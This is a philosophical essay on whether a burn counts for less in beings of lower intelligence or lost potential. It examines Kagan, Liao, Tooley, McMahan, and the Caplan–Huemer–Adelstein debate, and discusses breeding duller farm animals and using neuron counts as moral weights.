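Lloyd suspects that near misses seem worse mainly because of how they make people feel. Someone who is out buying coffee when Bill Gates visits the office to hand out $100 bills will probably be annoyed for days. A colleague who also misses the visit but is too stoical to care seems no worse off than if Gates had never come. The three patients can't regret the lives they might have had, so this explanation does not apply to them.

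These objections are part of a dilemma Lloyd poses for anyone who gives humans a higher status than animals. If status depends on a being's actual abilities, humans with severe impairment have a much lower status than other humans, which most people find unacceptable. If it depends on something else, such as species or what a being could have been, it is hard to see why that should matter so much. Lloyd avoids the dilemma by being a unitarian. Kagan can reply that possibilities simply do matter and that every theory has to start somewhere, so the second half of the dilemma is not a proof. But the fact that a burn hurts seems a much more obvious place to start.

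### Genes instead of possibilities

Liao (2010), in *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, tries to protect nearly all humans without appealing to species or potential. He argues that any being with the genetic basis for moral agency has rights. Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, explains that on this account the genes must be active and working together properly, but the being need not be a moral agent or have any prospect of becoming one. The teacher and the man who had the stroke both qualify because their injuries didn't change their genes. Liao holds that a rightholder's interests outweigh the comparable interests of an animal without rights, such as a turtle, so his account could determine who gets a painkiller.

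Genetic disorders are harder to classify. Liao distinguishes defects in the genes that form the basis of an ability from defects that undermine its development. In some disorders, a single faulty gene lets a substance build up until it poisons the brain, and a special diet started soon after birth can allow the child to develop normally. Liao takes this to show that the child had the genetic basis for moral agency all along.

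The engineered woman doesn't have the genetic basis for moral agency, because the engineers left it out. They could have produced the same mind by keeping all the genes for moral agency and adding one that poisons the developing brain, and on Liao's account she would then have had rights. Liao says only that the genetic basis is sufficient for rights, so he doesn't have to deny that she has rights even without it. But her rights would need some other ground, which might also protect the other two patients.

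Grau makes a similar point with a child called Betsy, whom radiation has left conscious but permanently unable to become a moral agent. Her doctors say that the damage only undermines the development of moral agency, so her parents, who accept Liao's theory, are relieved. Months later the doctors say that they mixed up the test results and that Betsy is missing one of the relevant genes. Nothing about her mind or behaviour has changed, but her parents must now wonder whether she has rights. Grau thinks that something as important as having rights can't depend on such a trivial distinction.

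The account may also cover too many beings. Liao accepts that a cabbage with the right genes, properly integrated, might have rights, though he thinks it might no longer be a cabbage. Grau imagines such a cabbage being damaged so that it can never feel or think. It would still have the genetic basis, so on this account its interests would outweigh those of a great ape, and apparently Betsy's too. Grau suggests that people value these genes because of the agency they normally produce. If so, it is hard to see why they should matter in a being that can never have that agency. Liao (2012), in *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, replies that Grau's objections do not undermine the account. Grau would rather say openly that humans have rights because they are human, which would at least protect the engineered woman.

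In a different kind of thought experiment, cells contain no genes, only a coloured fluid whose exact shade determines everything about how a body and brain develop. People with severe intellectual disability caused by their fluid would have a different shade from everyone else. The fluid has no separate parts, so it could not contain an intact basis for moral agency alongside a defect. But these people would live the same lives and feel the same pain as people with similar disabilities in our world, and it is hard to believe that they would have fewer rights.

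Liao could fairly reply that his criterion is only sufficient for having rights, so it need not cover every possible world. But something else must then explain why the disabled people in the imagined world have rights. That explanation would probably apply in our world too, leaving little for the genes to explain.

### The kitten that could have had a human mind

Kagan and Liao both try to extend the protection that persons have to beings that are not persons. Tooley argues in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972) that a being does not have a right to life merely because it will become a person. He imagines a chemical that would make a kitten grow into a cat with a human mind if it were injected into the kitten's brain. Such a cat would have the same right to life as an adult human. But Tooley thinks that killing a newborn kitten instead of injecting it would not be seriously wrong, just as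 killing a newborn kitten is not seriously wrong now.

Suppose somebody accidentally injects a kitten with a chemical that will cause it to develop a human mind. Tooley argues that stopping this process before the mind develops is no worse than never starting it, if the motives are the same and stopping it takes very little effort. Since it is not seriously wrong to leave a kitten uninjected, it would not be seriously wrong to neutralise the chemical, or even to kill the kitten, at that stage. A human foetus has the same kind of potential as the injected kitten, so Tooley concludes that its potential can't give it a right to life either.

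The weak point is the claim that stopping the process is no worse than not starting it. Tooley supports it by comparing a man who shoots his enemy with a man who gladly lets a bomb kill his enemy when a warning would have saved him. The two men's conduct seems equally bad, but both victims already have a right to life. Tooley also restricts the principle to processes in which only the final outcome matters morally. Someone who thinks potential matters will say the injected kitten has already gained something important, so the principle doesn't apply to it.

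A small change to Tooley's case makes it a test of lost potential. Suppose a vet injects a kitten by accident and neutralises the chemical before it has any effect. The kitten could very easily have become a person and now never will. On Kagan's view, that should make it a strong modal person, even though its mind is no different from any other kitten's. If it later burned a paw, its pain would count for more than the same pain in a kitten that was never likely to receive the chemical. A defender of Kagan could accept this, but few people would want a vet to consider past injections when deciding which kitten needs a painkiller more.

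Tooley thinks that only a being with a concept of itself as continuing through time has a serious right to life. But he thinks a kitten can have a right not to be tortured, because a being can want a sensation to stop without having any concept of itself. The three patients can all want pain to stop, whatever happened to their potential.

### The three burns

Kagan thinks a human's toothache matters more than a mouse's equally painful one, but a toothache may also disrupt more of a human's life. Lloyd tries to remove this difference by imagining that a human and a dog both stub a toe. The human was doing nothing in particular, and both pains are brief, unexpected and immediately forgotten. Lloyd thinks the two pains matter equally. Kagan agreed when he first heard the example, but later leaned towards thinking the human's pain counts for more, though he was less confident about this than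 about the toothache. A hierarchist could also say that moral status makes a difference only for more severe pains.

The three patients allow a cleaner comparison because they have the same abilities and we can stipulate how severe their burns are. A nurse can learn something about how much each is suffering by looking and listening. To apply modal personism or Liao's account, the nurse would also need to know about the crash, the timing of the stroke and the engineers' design. The table shows what each criterion implies, assuming none of the patients now has a concept of a continuing self.

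| Criterion | Teacher injured at forty | Man injured before birth | Woman engineered without higher cognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt pain alone | Burn counts in full | Burn counts in full | Burn counts in full |
| Present intelligence | Burn counts for less | Burn counts for less | Burn counts for less |
| Being human | Burn counts in full | Burn counts in full | Burn counts in full |
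| Kagan's modal personism | Burn counts for more than a cow's | Burn counts for more than a cow's, if he existed before the stroke | Burn may count no more than a cow's |
| Liao's genetic basis | Has rights | Has rights | Rights need some other ground |
| Tooley's concept of self | Can have a right not to be tortured, but has no serious right to life | Can have a right not to be tortured, but has no serious right to life | Can have a right not to be tortured, but has no serious right to life |
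| McMahan's native potential (misfortune only) | Very unfortunate | Unfortunate, if he existed before the stroke | Not unfortunate for having a simple mind |

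## A human body with the mind of an insect: weighing pain by intelligence

Anyone who thinks a burn matters less in a patient with low intelligence should be able to say roughly how much less. Most philosophers who hold this view give no figure, or give one only as an illustration, but the economist Bryan Caplan is an exception. In a long argument with the philosopher Michael Huemer, which ran on the blog EconLog in 2016 and resumed in 2021, he said he would sacrifice a million cows to save one creature of normal human intelligence. He defended the same position in 2025 against the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein. The exchange is informal, but Caplan openly accepts consequences that more cautious writers avoid.

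### Caplan's argument from insects

Huemer thinks it is wrong to cause an enormous amount of suffering for a minor benefit, and concludes that people should stop buying meat from factory farms. Caplan replies by citing an estimate that American cars alone kill over 30 trillion insects a year. Drivers could spare many of them by driving 10% less. Caplan would find that easier than giving up meat, yet even animal campaigners don't seem to think people have to drive less. He wants Huemer to concede that causing great pain for a small gain is sometimes permissible, and that one reason is the victim's low intelligence.

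The argument works only if the drivers believe that insects feel pain. Caplan thinks insects probably do, because pain helps animals survive. But Huemer doubted it in 2016, and many drivers have surely never considered it. Adelstein (2025), in *Bryan Caplan Replied To Me On Bugs*, imagines scientists discovering that every square inch of wall is a separate conscious being in unbearable agony. Almost everyone now believes that building houses is fine, but they formed that belief without knowing about the agony, so it would be no evidence that the agony didn't matter. The same seems true of beliefs about driving.

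Huemer also asked whether Caplan's view would permit people to torture humans with intellectual disability for fun. In *Reply to Huemer on Ethical Treatment of Animals (including Bugs)*, Caplan (2016) answered that it depends on how limited the victim is. He said that almost all people with intellectual disability are far more intelligent than insects, but that if a creature that looked human literally had the mind of a bug, it would be "morally appropriate to treat him like a bug". This is at least consistent, because if intelligence determines how much pain matters, looking human doesn't make it matter more.

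Caplan thinks babies are a stronger objection, because they are much less intelligent than adults and everyone knows it is wrong to hurt them. He therefore makes an exception for creatures that will normally develop human-level intelligence, which he says also matter a great deal, though probably less than those that already have it. When he reopened the debate on Econlib in 2021, he added that babies are in one sense highly intelligent, because intelligence is roughly the ability to learn, and babies learn a language within a couple of years.

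Huemer finds the exception even less plausible than the original view. It makes the badness of a present pain depend on what happens years later and, worse, on what normally happens to beings of that sort, whether or not it happens to this one. It is hard to see how other people's development could affect how much a baby's burn matters.

The word "normally" is also ambiguous when applied to the human with a bug's mind. If the relevant group is humans, the exception covers this creature, because humans normally develop intelligence, and Caplan was wrong to say that people may treat it like a bug. If the relevant group is beings with the same kind of brain, the exception covers neither the creature nor a baby born with a severe and permanent impairment. Caplan seems to need the second reading to defend his claim about the creature.

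### Huemer's graph

Huemer first assumed that Caplan took the badness of pain to be proportional to intelligence. Caplan replied that it rises much faster than intelligence does. Huemer had argued that even if a farm animal's pain were only a thousandth as bad as a human's, the meat industry would still be as bad as torturing 50 million people in concentration camps. Caplan thought a thousandth was far too high, and offered his trade of a million cows for one human.

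That trade is about lives, and Caplan's figure for pain might be different. If it is also a million, the meat industry would, by Huemer's arithmetic, be as bad as torturing 50,000 people. That is a thousandth of 50 million, but most people would still not accept it for the sake of cheaper meat, so Caplan may need an even larger discount.

Huemer drew Caplan's view as a graph, with intelligence on the horizontal axis and the badness of a given pain on the vertical axis. The line is almost flat up to the intelligence of a typical cow. Somewhere between a typical cow and a typical human, it rises steeply to about a million times its previous height, then becomes almost flat again.

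Caplan needs the low, flat stretch so that the pain of billions of farm animals adds up to very little, and the steep rise so that similar pain in far fewer humans still matters a great deal. The flat top keeps Einstein's headaches from mattering vastly more than anyone else's, and it means that aliens far more intelligent than humans can't justify torturing us for mild amusement.

Huemer accepts that the view is consistent but thinks it is ad hoc. He argues that nobody would have guessed from thinking about pain that its badness followed this curve. But people would have a motive to invent the curve, because it puts the rise above the intelligence of every animal they like to eat and below that of every human. He compares the view to a theory, also consistent, that someone might have held in the era of slavery, in which a person's welfare matters less the darker their skin, with a sudden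 drop just beyond the shade of a suntanned European.

In *Yet Another Reply to Huemer on the Ethical Treatment of Animals* (2016), Caplan says that the graph accurately describes his view, and that the gap in intelligence between cows and humans may be so large that even a straight line would give similar results. He rejects the comparison with skin colour because he thinks it's obvious that mental traits affect moral value and physical traits don't. He responds to the charge of bias by pointing out that utilitarians similarly accuse rich people of being too biased to see that they should give all their spare money to the poor. He says he has tried hard to correct for any bias against animals and keeps getting the same answer.

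His main defence is that the view needs no explanation. He finds it self-evident that the well-being of creatures with human intelligence matters far more than that of cows, and he thinks most beings who can understand the claim agree. Most people probably do rank humans far above cows, but they may do so because humans have more to lose, because they favour their own species, or because they think cows feel less. They could hold any of these views without thinking that the same pain is a million times worse in a more intelligent being. In *Ethics and Insecticide*, Caplan (2025) admits that the debate was perhaps his worst failure of persuasion, and that at least two friends ended up on the other side.

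In a comment on Huemer's post, David Friedman objected that the shape of the graph's curve depends on how one measures intelligence, and that nobody knows what it would mean for a human to be a million times as intelligent as an ant. He is right, and if we stretch the bottom axis enough between the cow and the human, the cliff becomes a gentle slope. But stretching the axis doesn't change the heights. On the graph, the same pain is still a million times worse in the human, and that difference still needs explaining.

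### Ten steps from a human to a cow

Those heights are enough to run a test that follows from the figure of a million, though nobody in the debate ran it. Suppose engineers create eleven humans whose intelligence falls in ten equal steps, from typical in the first to that of a cow in the last. All eleven have the same burn on the forearm, and the pain has a value of −10 for each of them.

Over the ten steps, the badness of the burn has to fall by a factor of a million. If every step has the same effect, each one cuts the badness to about a quarter of what it was, since 4^10 is 1,048,576. If some steps have a smaller effect, others must have a larger one, so at least one step must cut the badness to about a quarter or less, however one measures intelligence.

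The table shows three ways to divide the fall in badness among the steps. In the second, the badness falls by the same amount at each step, as on Caplan's straight line. In the third, the whole fall happens at the fifth step, which is an extreme version of Huemer's graph.

| Steps below typical intelligence | Same proportion each time | Straight line | Single cliff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
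| 1 | −2.5 | −9 | −10 |
| 4 | −0.04 | −6 | −10 |
| 5 | −0.01 | −5 | −0.00001 |
| 9 | −0.00004 | −1 | −0.00001 |
| 10 | −0.00001 | −0.00001 | −0.00001 |
| Largest cut at one step | about 4 times | about 100,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The straight line is less moderate than it sounds, because it drops very sharply at the end. After nine steps, the burn counts for a tenth as much as a typical human's, and the tenth step divides that weight by about 100,000. The straight line also makes small differences in intelligence between ordinary people matter. Huemer borrows an example from a former colleague, David Barnett, in which two people with headaches have only one aspirin between them, and one scored higher on an IQ test. Hardly anyone thinks the higher score is a reason to give that person the aspirin. On the straight line it is a reason, though a tiny one if the gap between humans and cows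 is as large as Caplan believes. The flat top of the graph avoids this result.

Even the mildest version has odd consequences. Suppose a nurse has one painkiller and two patients, the typical human and the human one step down. If the burn counts for a quarter as much in the second patient, the nurse should treat the first even if that patient's pain is only −3 and the second's is −10.

Caplan's best answer is that losing a tenth of the difference in intelligence between a human and a cow is a large loss, so a fourfold difference in how bad the pain is needn't be absurd. If the engineers took a thousand steps instead of ten, each step would have to make the pain only about 1.4% less bad, and nobody has a firm intuition about a difference that small. Small changes can add up to very large ones, as when a child grows into an adult without becoming one on any particular day.

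This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the test proves there must be a sudden jump, but it doesn't help with the real people whose intelligence falls between a typical human's and a cow's. Caplan wants nearly all of them to count in full or almost in full, so he has to keep the graph flat for the first several steps. The more people he protects this way, the steeper the drop just below them. If the first five steps make no difference, each of the other five must cut the badness about sixteenfold on average.

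Caplan says that most people with intellectual disability are much more intelligent than almost any animal. Huemer disagrees, citing crows that solve problems by displacing water and a parrot that answers questions requiring abstraction. He also describes meeting a colleague's sister, who could not talk and seemed to him less competent than a typical adult animal. Kittay would reasonably object that one meeting is a poor basis for that judgement. But Caplan's view shouldn't depend on how the sister's intelligence compares with an animal's. Even if she could solve fewer problems than a crow, few people would conclude that her pain hardly mattered.

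Caplan could also explain the steep part of the graph by saying that a particular ability appears there, such as language or the ability to act on reasons. But then that ability matters rather than intelligence in general, and he would still have to explain why a burn matters so much less in a being without it. Huemer asks readers to imagine putting a hand on a hot stove and to consider whether the pain is bad partly because they can learn a lot. A reader commenting on Caplan's 2025 post *Reflections on Ethical Vegetarianism* suggests a version of the ten-step test that people can try on themselves, by imagining that they gradually become less intelligent and seeing whether their pain stops mattering at some point.

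### Damaging the mind first

Huemer (2021), in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value: Huemer's Response*, imagines a patient about to have surgery in a hospital that has run out of painkillers. The anaesthetist proposes that the staff strap the patient down and give a drug that drastically but temporarily lowers intelligence. The patient would still feel the surgeons cutting. On Caplan's view, the patient would be too stupid for the pain to be bad, yet nobody would agree to the plan.

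The drug case is a weak objection to Caplan's full view because the drug will wear off, so the patient can still be counted as a being that normally has human-level intelligence. A case of permanent injury, which isn't in the debate, avoids this reply. Suppose a torturer first permanently destroys most of a victim's higher cognition, leaving the victim with the intelligence of a cow but an intact capacity for pain. If the badness of pain depends on the victim's present intelligence, a burn that would have counted as −10 now counts as −0.00001. The torturer has made the burning a million times less bad by injuring the victim first.

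A defender can rightly reply that destroying someone's mind is itself a terrible wrong, so the torturer has acted far worse overall. The view therefore doesn't recommend damaging people before hurting them. But if a car crash left the victim in this condition, as it did the schoolteacher with the burned arm, a torturer who arrives a year later isn't responsible for the loss of her mind, and on this view the burning itself still counts for almost nothing.

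Huemer put a similar case to Caplan in 2021. Brain damage has left a person with about the abilities of a normal cow, so the person can still walk around, eat, and feel pleasure and pain. Huemer asked whether it would be acceptable to torture this person for a little temporary pleasure. Caplan had already said that people routinely consider euthanasia or "pulling the plug" when humans fall to the mental level of an animal, but that concerns whether to end a life. Doctors who withdraw life support usually try to make sure the patient feels no pain, which suggests they think the pain still matters. In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value: Rejoinder to Huemer* (2021), Caplan answers many of Huemer's points but not this one or the one about the anaesthetist.

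Perhaps Caplan's best option is to count past intelligence as well. The schoolteacher's burn would then matter because she once had a typical mind, while the human designed to have an insect's mind would still get no protection. This would match more of people's intuitions, but it would make the badness of a burn depend on the victim's history, which faces much the same objection as making it depend on lost potential.

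### Beings far more intelligent than humans

The flat top of Caplan's graph also needs a justification. If pain became a million times worse between the cow and the human, it is unclear why it should stop getting worse just above the human. A reader of Caplan's 2021 post argued that on any smooth, rising curve, aliens could be intelligent enough to be entitled to torture humans for amusement, and that only an arbitrary threshold could prevent this. This isn't quite right, because a smooth curve can level off towards a ceiling, but that ceiling would still need to be explained.

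Philosophers have discussed a similar question about "post-persons", beings with minds so enhanced that they might have a higher moral status than ordinary people. The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that such beings are possible. On the kind of view he discusses, a being has the status of a person if it can reason about what to do, or can hold others accountable and be held accountable by them. Because this is a threshold, someone who reasons much better than other people still has the same moral status as they do.

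Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies with a distinction he takes from Thomas Douglas. No improvement above a strong threshold changes moral status, whereas a large enough improvement above a weak threshold could, though moderate ones don't. Agar compares a language school that puts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal and still belong in the same class, but there is a class above them. The equality of all existing persons is consistent with either kind of threshold, because no existing person is more than moderately above the others.

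Buchanan also asks what a higher status would be based on, since nobody seems able to describe it. Agar answers that we should expect this, because if the basis is a cognitive ability that humans lack, humans won't properly understand it. He adds that a being of lower status might notice that others often make beings like itself suffer, without understanding why those others think this is justified. The engineered humans near the bottom of the ten-step series would be in that position. Agar accepts, though, that our inability to describe a higher status is equally compatible with no such status existing.

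DeGrazia imagines a population of post-persons in the year 2145 who typically learn ten or twelve languages and rarely make errors of moral judgement. He thinks their reason for ranking themselves above ordinary people would be about as strong as ordinary people's reason for ranking themselves above animals. He is tentatively inclined to give up the idea of levels of moral status. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* draws the opposite conclusion and argues that people who base status on thresholds in such abilities are committed to giving radically enhanced persons a higher status.

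If post-persons exceeded humans by as much as humans exceed cows, and the graph had a second rise of the same size, a post-person's itch of −0.0001 would count as −100 and so matter more than a human's burn of −10. Almost everyone would reject this, but Douglas warns that disliking a conclusion because it would be bad for us is no evidence that it is false. Huemer makes the same charge of bias against the flat top of Caplan's graph, and it also applies to anyone who rejects levels of status only because humans might not be at the top.

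Buchanan's threshold is probably the best available justification for a graph of this shape. If what matters is whether a being can give and respond to reasons, it makes sense that the line is flat among beings that can't, rises quickly where the ability appears, and is flat again among beings that can. But newborn babies and some adults with severe intellectual disability can't give or respond to reasons, so this defence would put them at the bottom with the cow unless Caplan protected them in some other way. The threshold also mainly concerns what nobody may do to a person, such as sacrificing one person to benefit others. It doesn't explain why the ability to respond to reasons should make a burn a million times worse.

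### Whether less intelligent minds are less conscious of pain

Huemer thinks intelligence may matter indirectly. He suggests that consciousness comes in degrees, and that a pain is worse the more conscious of it one is. A pain is less bad when the person manages to attend to something else, and a completely unconscious pain, if one were possible, wouldn't be bad at all. If less intelligent creatures are generally less conscious, their pains are generally less bad. Huemer accepts that the same would be true of babies, but notes that they are also easier to hurt and may suffer lasting damage.

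Unlike Caplan's theory, this one explains why intelligence would matter, and it implies a much smaller difference. Huemer thinks a cow's pain might reasonably be less bad than a human's, but not a million times less bad.

Caplan doubts that low intelligence implies low consciousness. He expects simpler creatures to concentrate on their physical survival, while the minds of intelligent creatures often wander to impractical topics. Huemer's own example supports this doubt. To distract yourself from a pain you need something else to think about, and a cow with a burned leg may not have much. Still, attention isn't quite the same as degree of consciousness. A very drowsy person might attend to nothing except a toothache and still feel it only dimly.

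If Caplan is right about this, weaker feelings can't explain why a cow's pain matters so little, so intelligence has to account for the whole difference. Huemer's theory, by contrast, is compatible with a sentience-based account, because it concerns how much pain there is. It gives the nurse no reason to favour either patient if both burns really are −10, but it casts some doubt on whether the burns could be equal. The studies of pain in people with dementia or intellectual disability found little sign that their pain was fainter, but none of those people had a mind as simple as an insect's.

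Huemer and Adelstein discussed insects in a conversation that Caplan published as *Ethics and Insecticide: The Transcript* (2025). Huemer suggested that insects, whose brains are about a millionth the size of ours, might be only a millionth as sentient as we are, or not sentient at all. If so, a sentience-based account would give nearly the same weights as Caplan's graph, but for a different reason. Adelstein thinks neuron count is a poor guide to an experience's intensity, and would put insects within a few orders of magnitude of humans.

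Huemer also mentioned reports that badly injured insects carry on eating or mating. Adelstein replied that insects may feel a sharp pain at the moment of injury but no lasting pain, because lasting pain would be of little use to such short-lived animals. If that is true, a human with an insect's mind might feel the boiling water as intensely as anyone but stop hurting soon afterwards. A nurse should then take the pain's shorter duration into account, regardless of how much intelligence matters.

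### A hundred million people with insect minds

Adelstein suspects that people dismiss insects because insects are tiny and look strange, and because nobody can imagine how many there are. To correct for their size and appearance, he imagines them with human bodies. He estimates that there are about 100 million insects for every person, so in his thought experiment you live in a country with 100 million people who have the minds of insects. Some are starving, some are twitching in pain, and some are bleeding to death on the pavement. Adelstein thinks it would be obvious that your own welfare was not the only thing that mattered.

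Each member of this crowd of a hundred million is like Caplan's human with the mind of a bug. Caplan has said that people may treat one such creature like a bug, so he would presumably say the same about the crowd. But if each member counted for even a millionth as much as a typical human, together they would count for as much as a hundred humans. To make the crowd matter less than one typical human in the same pain, Caplan would have to give each member less than a hundred-millionth of that human's weight.

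The example corrects for one bias but may introduce another. When we picture a human face in pain, we imagine a human mind with human fears, although Adelstein has stipulated that there isn't one. Some of our horror may come from that mistake. A fairer test would tell people what each creature feels and what it can think, but not what its body looks like. Most people would probably still care about the pain, though perhaps less urgently.

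Adelstein has two further arguments that don't depend on how the victims look. One is that a person on fire isn't reasoning or planning, because the pain takes up their whole mind, so it is hard to see why their ability to reason should affect how bad the pain is. This resembles McMahan's description of his kidney stones. Caplan could reply that someone's intelligence matters even when they aren't using it, just as people keep their rights when they fall asleep. That view is possible, but it further weakens the connection between intelligence and pain.

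The other argument asks us to suppose that a lobster in boiling water felt 10,000 times as much pain as a human would. Adelstein says that Caplan's view would still give us virtually no reason not to boil it. If the lobster's pain had a weight of one millionth, it would count for a hundredth as much as a human's pain in the same water. That is more than nothing, especially for someone who boils lobsters every week, but far less than such extreme suffering seems to deserve.

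Caplan thinks Adelstein, a utilitarian, begs the question. The claim that a headache is bad regardless of the sufferer's intelligence follows trivially from utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. Many people, Caplan says, think a random human's headache is obviously worse than the painful death of a random mouse, and if they are right, utilitarianism is wrong. But people who reject utilitarianism can still accept the claim about headaches, as Huemer does and Regan could. Caplan is more convincing when he says that neither side can prove its starting point and that everyone has to compare how plausible the premises and their consequences are. On that test, the claim that pain is bad because of how it feels does better than a graph that people would have to redraw for each new case.

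### McMahan's unconnected individual

The most serious argument that pain could matter less in a very simple mind is based on McMahan's imagined beings, which feel pleasure and pain but have no memory, desires or intentions. He calls such a being an "unconnected individual" because nothing in its mind links one moment of its life to the next. He doesn't claim that any exist, though he thinks some very simple animals might qualify.

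McMahan argues that unconnected individuals are replaceable, meaning that nothing of value would be lost if one ceased to exist and another immediately began to have exactly the same pleasant experiences. He concludes that such a being doesn't matter in itself, although its pleasures and pains do. In his terms, it has moral standing, because there is a reason to stop its pain for its own sake, but it lacks moral status, a term he uses more narrowly than most writers do. He thinks there is a stronger reason to prevent a person's pain, because the person matters as well as the pain.

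In McMahan's example, an unconnected individual has a pain of −100 and a person has a pain of −90. If being a person doubles the strength of the reason to help, the person's pain counts as −180, and the person should get the painkiller despite feeling slightly less pain. McMahan also considers whether status might add to the strength of the reason instead of multiplying it. He thinks the added amount would at least have to grow with the pain, since a fixed amount would be the same for a scratch as for a kidney stone.

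We can't easily tell whether we have imagined the case correctly. McMahan says that the being experiences its pain as aversive but has no desires. Some readers will doubt that it is suffering if it doesn't want the pain to stop. But wanting the pain to stop is a desire, and perhaps gives the being a slight connection to the next moment, when it could get relief. Duration also makes the case hard to imagine. For a person, part of an hour of pain is knowing that it has gone on for a long time. An unconnected individual has only a succession of painful moments, none of which feels like part of an hour. Readers who think its pain matters less may think so because it seems to suffer less.

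The argument also applies to fewer beings than one might expect. McMahan says all adult mammals have memories, beliefs and desires, so a human with a cow's mind would not be an unconnected individual. A human with an insect's mind might not be one either. Adelstein says insects avoid places where they have been hurt and will put up with some pain to get food, and both behaviors seem to require some link between moments.

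McMahan may be right about unconnected individuals, but his view is far from Caplan's. As an illustration, McMahan uses a multiplier of 2, which would make a person's burn count twice as much as the same burn in a being with no memory, no desires and no sense of a next moment. Caplan's figure, if applied to pain, would make a person's burn count a million times as much as the same burn in a cow.

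## Farm animals bred to be less intelligent

If the same pain matters less in a less intelligent animal, farmers could make farming less bad by breeding less intelligent animals, without changing how the animals are kept. A few people have considered breeding such animals, though mostly because they think the animals would suffer less.

*Eating Stupid Pigs* (Kaisth, 2017) asks whether radical genetic engineering could make factory farms ethical. Farmers keep sows in crates too small to turn around in, and castrate male piglets without painkillers. Kaisth thinks this seems even worse because pigs are clever enough to play simple video games. Kaisth traces this reaction to an assumption that a creature's capacity to suffer is proportional to its intelligence, the depth of its feelings and the complexity of its awareness. Someone on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good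 as possible, similarly asked why nobody was breeding chickens to be less intelligent.

Breeding might make pigs less intelligent without making them less able to feel pain, because a piglet doesn't need much intelligence to feel a knife cut. One reader who discussed *Eating Stupid Pigs* online accepted that farming stupid "pygs" might be better than farming pigs, but objected that pygs would still feel pain and that people would have just as strong an obligation to reduce it. The same reader would accept farming pygs with no brains, because they would feel nothing.

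One reply to the chicken proposal was that nobody has shown a link between low intelligence and being born unable to feel pain. Another was that a drastic enough change to the brain, such as a lobotomy, would probably reduce both intelligence and the capacity for pain. If so, the farming would be less bad because the chickens would feel less pain, and their lower intelligence would be a side effect.

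Kaisth also writes that killing a dolphin is more immoral than squashing a spider, because the dolphin is more conscious. This comparison is about killing, and breeding duller pigs might make slaughter somewhat less bad. On McMahan's account of death, a duller pig would have weaker connections to its later self, so it would lose less by being killed. But breeding duller pigs would not reduce the pain of castration.

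### Would a duller animal feel less pain?

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins (2011) speculates the opposite, that slow learners may need more intense pain. He argues that a clever animal can often work out for itself what to avoid, while a less clever one might need "a massive wallop of pain" to learn the same lesson. Rethink Priorities add that intense pain distracts an animal from everything else, so evolution should favour the weakest pain that is still effective.

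Understanding Animal Research, a group that defends animal research, accepts in *But can they suffer* that we should give animals the benefit of the doubt, but objects that Dawkins leaves out anticipation, which can make even a pinprick worse. Anticipation affects how much a clever animal suffers overall, though not how strong the pain itself is. Another objection is that intelligence gives an animal more ways to act against its evolutionary interests, as humans did by inventing contraception, so a clever species may need strong pains to deter it. The conjecture also can't apply to an animal that is unable to learn at all, because pain could teach it nothing. Dawkins himself says that plants have no nervous system capable of learning such a lesson.

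Even if the conjecture is right, it concerns species that evolved over a very long time. A pig recently engineered to be less intelligent would still have the pain system of its more intelligent ancestors. Its pain would probably be neither stronger nor weaker, but the pig might get hurt more often. If an ordinary pig learns to avoid an electric fence after two shocks and a less intelligent pig needs six, the less intelligent pig suffers three times as much.

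Dawkins concludes that people should treat branding cattle, or castrating animals without anaesthetic, as morally equivalent to doing the same to humans. His argument doesn't fully support this, because someone could agree that a cow's pain is as strong as a human's and still think it counts for less. His conclusion also depends on the unitarian view that equal pain counts equally whoever feels it, which an argument about what pain is for can't establish.

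### Counting neurons

Some people use the number of neurons in an animal's brain as a rough measure of its moral weight. If this measure were accurate, breeding animals with smaller brains would almost automatically reduce the harm of farming. The philosopher Adam Shriver examined this measure for Rethink Priorities. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so on this measure a unit of human welfare counts about 390 times as much as a unit of chicken welfare.

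Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, compares raising the welfare of ten humans by two points each with doing the same for 5,000 chickens, each given a weight of 0.002564. The humans gain 10 × 2 = 20 and the chickens gain 5,000 × 2 × 0.002564 = 25.64, so the chickens should come first. Shriver mistakenly puts the chickens' gain at 12.82 and concludes that the humans should. Even a very low weight therefore doesn't make animals negligible when there are enough of them.

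Neuron counts have some advantages. Scientists can measure them, they roughly match people's intuitions about which animals matter more, and using them is better than ignoring animals altogether. Rethink Priorities also accept that pain needs some minimum of processing, since an animal presumably has to represent its body, register how strong the pain is, and connect the pain to behaviour. But that only shows that an animal can have too few neurons to feel pain, not that doubling the number doubles the pain.

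The evidence for a consistent relationship between brain size and pain is poor. Some studies have found that people who are more sensitive to pain have a thicker cortex in one region, while others have linked more pain to less volume in pain-related regions. The number of neurons is also an unreliable measure of intelligence. Birds have small, closely packed neurons, probably because a flying animal has to stay light, and large bodies need extra neurons to sense and move. Bees have few neurons, yet they play and can use one sense to recognise an object they first encountered through another.

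Rethink Priorities concludes that neuron counts should be only one of several factors in estimating moral weight. For selectively bred animals, they may deserve even less influence than that. Domestic animals already have brains 15 to 35% smaller than those of their wild relatives, but this is no reason to think a farm pig minds castration less than a wild boar would. A neuron count would also give the apallial mice a lower moral weight, although nobody knows whether they feel any less pain.

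### Equal pains and unequal animals

A sentience-based account doesn't have to treat all animals alike, because some may feel more pain than others or suffer in ways that others can't. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom Rethink Priorities classes as a unitarian, says that more complex forms of life have more capabilities that can be damaged, and so can be harmed in more ways. On this view, an intelligent pig in a bare pen may be worse off than a less intelligent one because it gets more bored.

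The table compares an ordinary pig with two hypothetical, less intelligent pigs. All the numbers are invented, and each shock from the fence counts as −1 for a pig with ordinary pain.

| Source of suffering | Ordinary pig | Duller pig, same pain | Duller pig, half the pain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Castration | −10 | −10 | −5 |
| Boredom in a bare pen | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| Shocks from the fence | 2 × −1 = −2 | 6 × −1 = −6 | 6 × −0.5 = −3 |
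| Total | −18 | −18 | −10 |

With these figures, the duller pig with ordinary pain is no better off overall, because its extra shocks cancel out its relief from boredom. The pig in the last column is better off, mostly because its pain is weaker. With different figures, the middle pig might be better off, and a unitarian would accept that too.

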